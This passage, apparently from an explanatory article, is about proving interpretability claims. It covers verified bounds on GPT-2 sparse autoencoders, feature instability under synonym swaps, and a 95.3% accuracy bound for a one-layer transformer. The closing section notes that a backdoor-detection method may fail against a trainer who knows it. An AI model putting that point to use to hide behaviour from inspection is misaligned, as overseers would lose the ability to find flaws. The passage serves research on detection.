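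Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer for any activations in a region around those of the paraphrases. In GPT-2, this bound was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. The differences that their attacks found also grew, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase. They retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the verifier's error region. This made the verified bound about 90% tighter and left fewer features active, about 14 on average.

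Even so, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would survive rewording. Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time when one word was replaced with a synonym, and an accurate stand-in should reflect that. Feature overlap alone therefore can't show whether the description is bad or the model is unstable.

Each guarantee also covers only one layer. Verifying a whole model would require the region of outputs from one layer to fit inside the region verified for the next. At GPT-2's layer 6, the verified region was about five times too small.

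None of these failures comes from pseudorandomness. The networks had learned to recognise images, compare numbers or predict text, and nobody had hidden a cipher in them. The clearest case is the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, where researchers know the algorithm but their shortest proofs still lose at least 29 percentage points to small errors. The sparse autoencoders failed because they only approximate the model and both they and the model are sensitive to wording. Retraining could reduce the approximation error by a large factor, and more robust models or better verifiers might reduce the rest.

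### What a tool's author should state

Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong. To compare a claim with the results above, a reader needs to know what access the tool has to the network, the class of networks, the input distribution, the error and the running time, none of which are given in a claim such as "Our tool finds hidden behaviour in language models".

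The 95.3% proof is an example of a complete claim. The program reads the weights of a one-layer, attention-only transformer of a stated size and computes a lower bound on its accuracy on uniformly random sequences, using about 2^25 operations. On 151 trained networks, the bound averaged 95.3%. The researchers state separately that the bound is valid for every network of this shape and that it was high on the trained networks they measured.

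For a tool meant to find backdoors, the description of the class of networks should also include who trained them, since a method that works on accidental flaws may fail against someone who knows the method. The error rate should be defined just as carefully, because "95% accurate" can mean that the tool is right about 95% of inputs to each network, or about every input to 95% of networks. In the second case, it may fail completely on the one network that matters. The author should also state whether they measured the error on samples or proved it for a whole region. In Hadad and colleagues' tests, finding a circuit by sampling took less than a second on average, while finding one with a proof took an average of about 3 to 90 minutes, depending on the network and the guarantee. The networks they tested were far smaller than any current language model.
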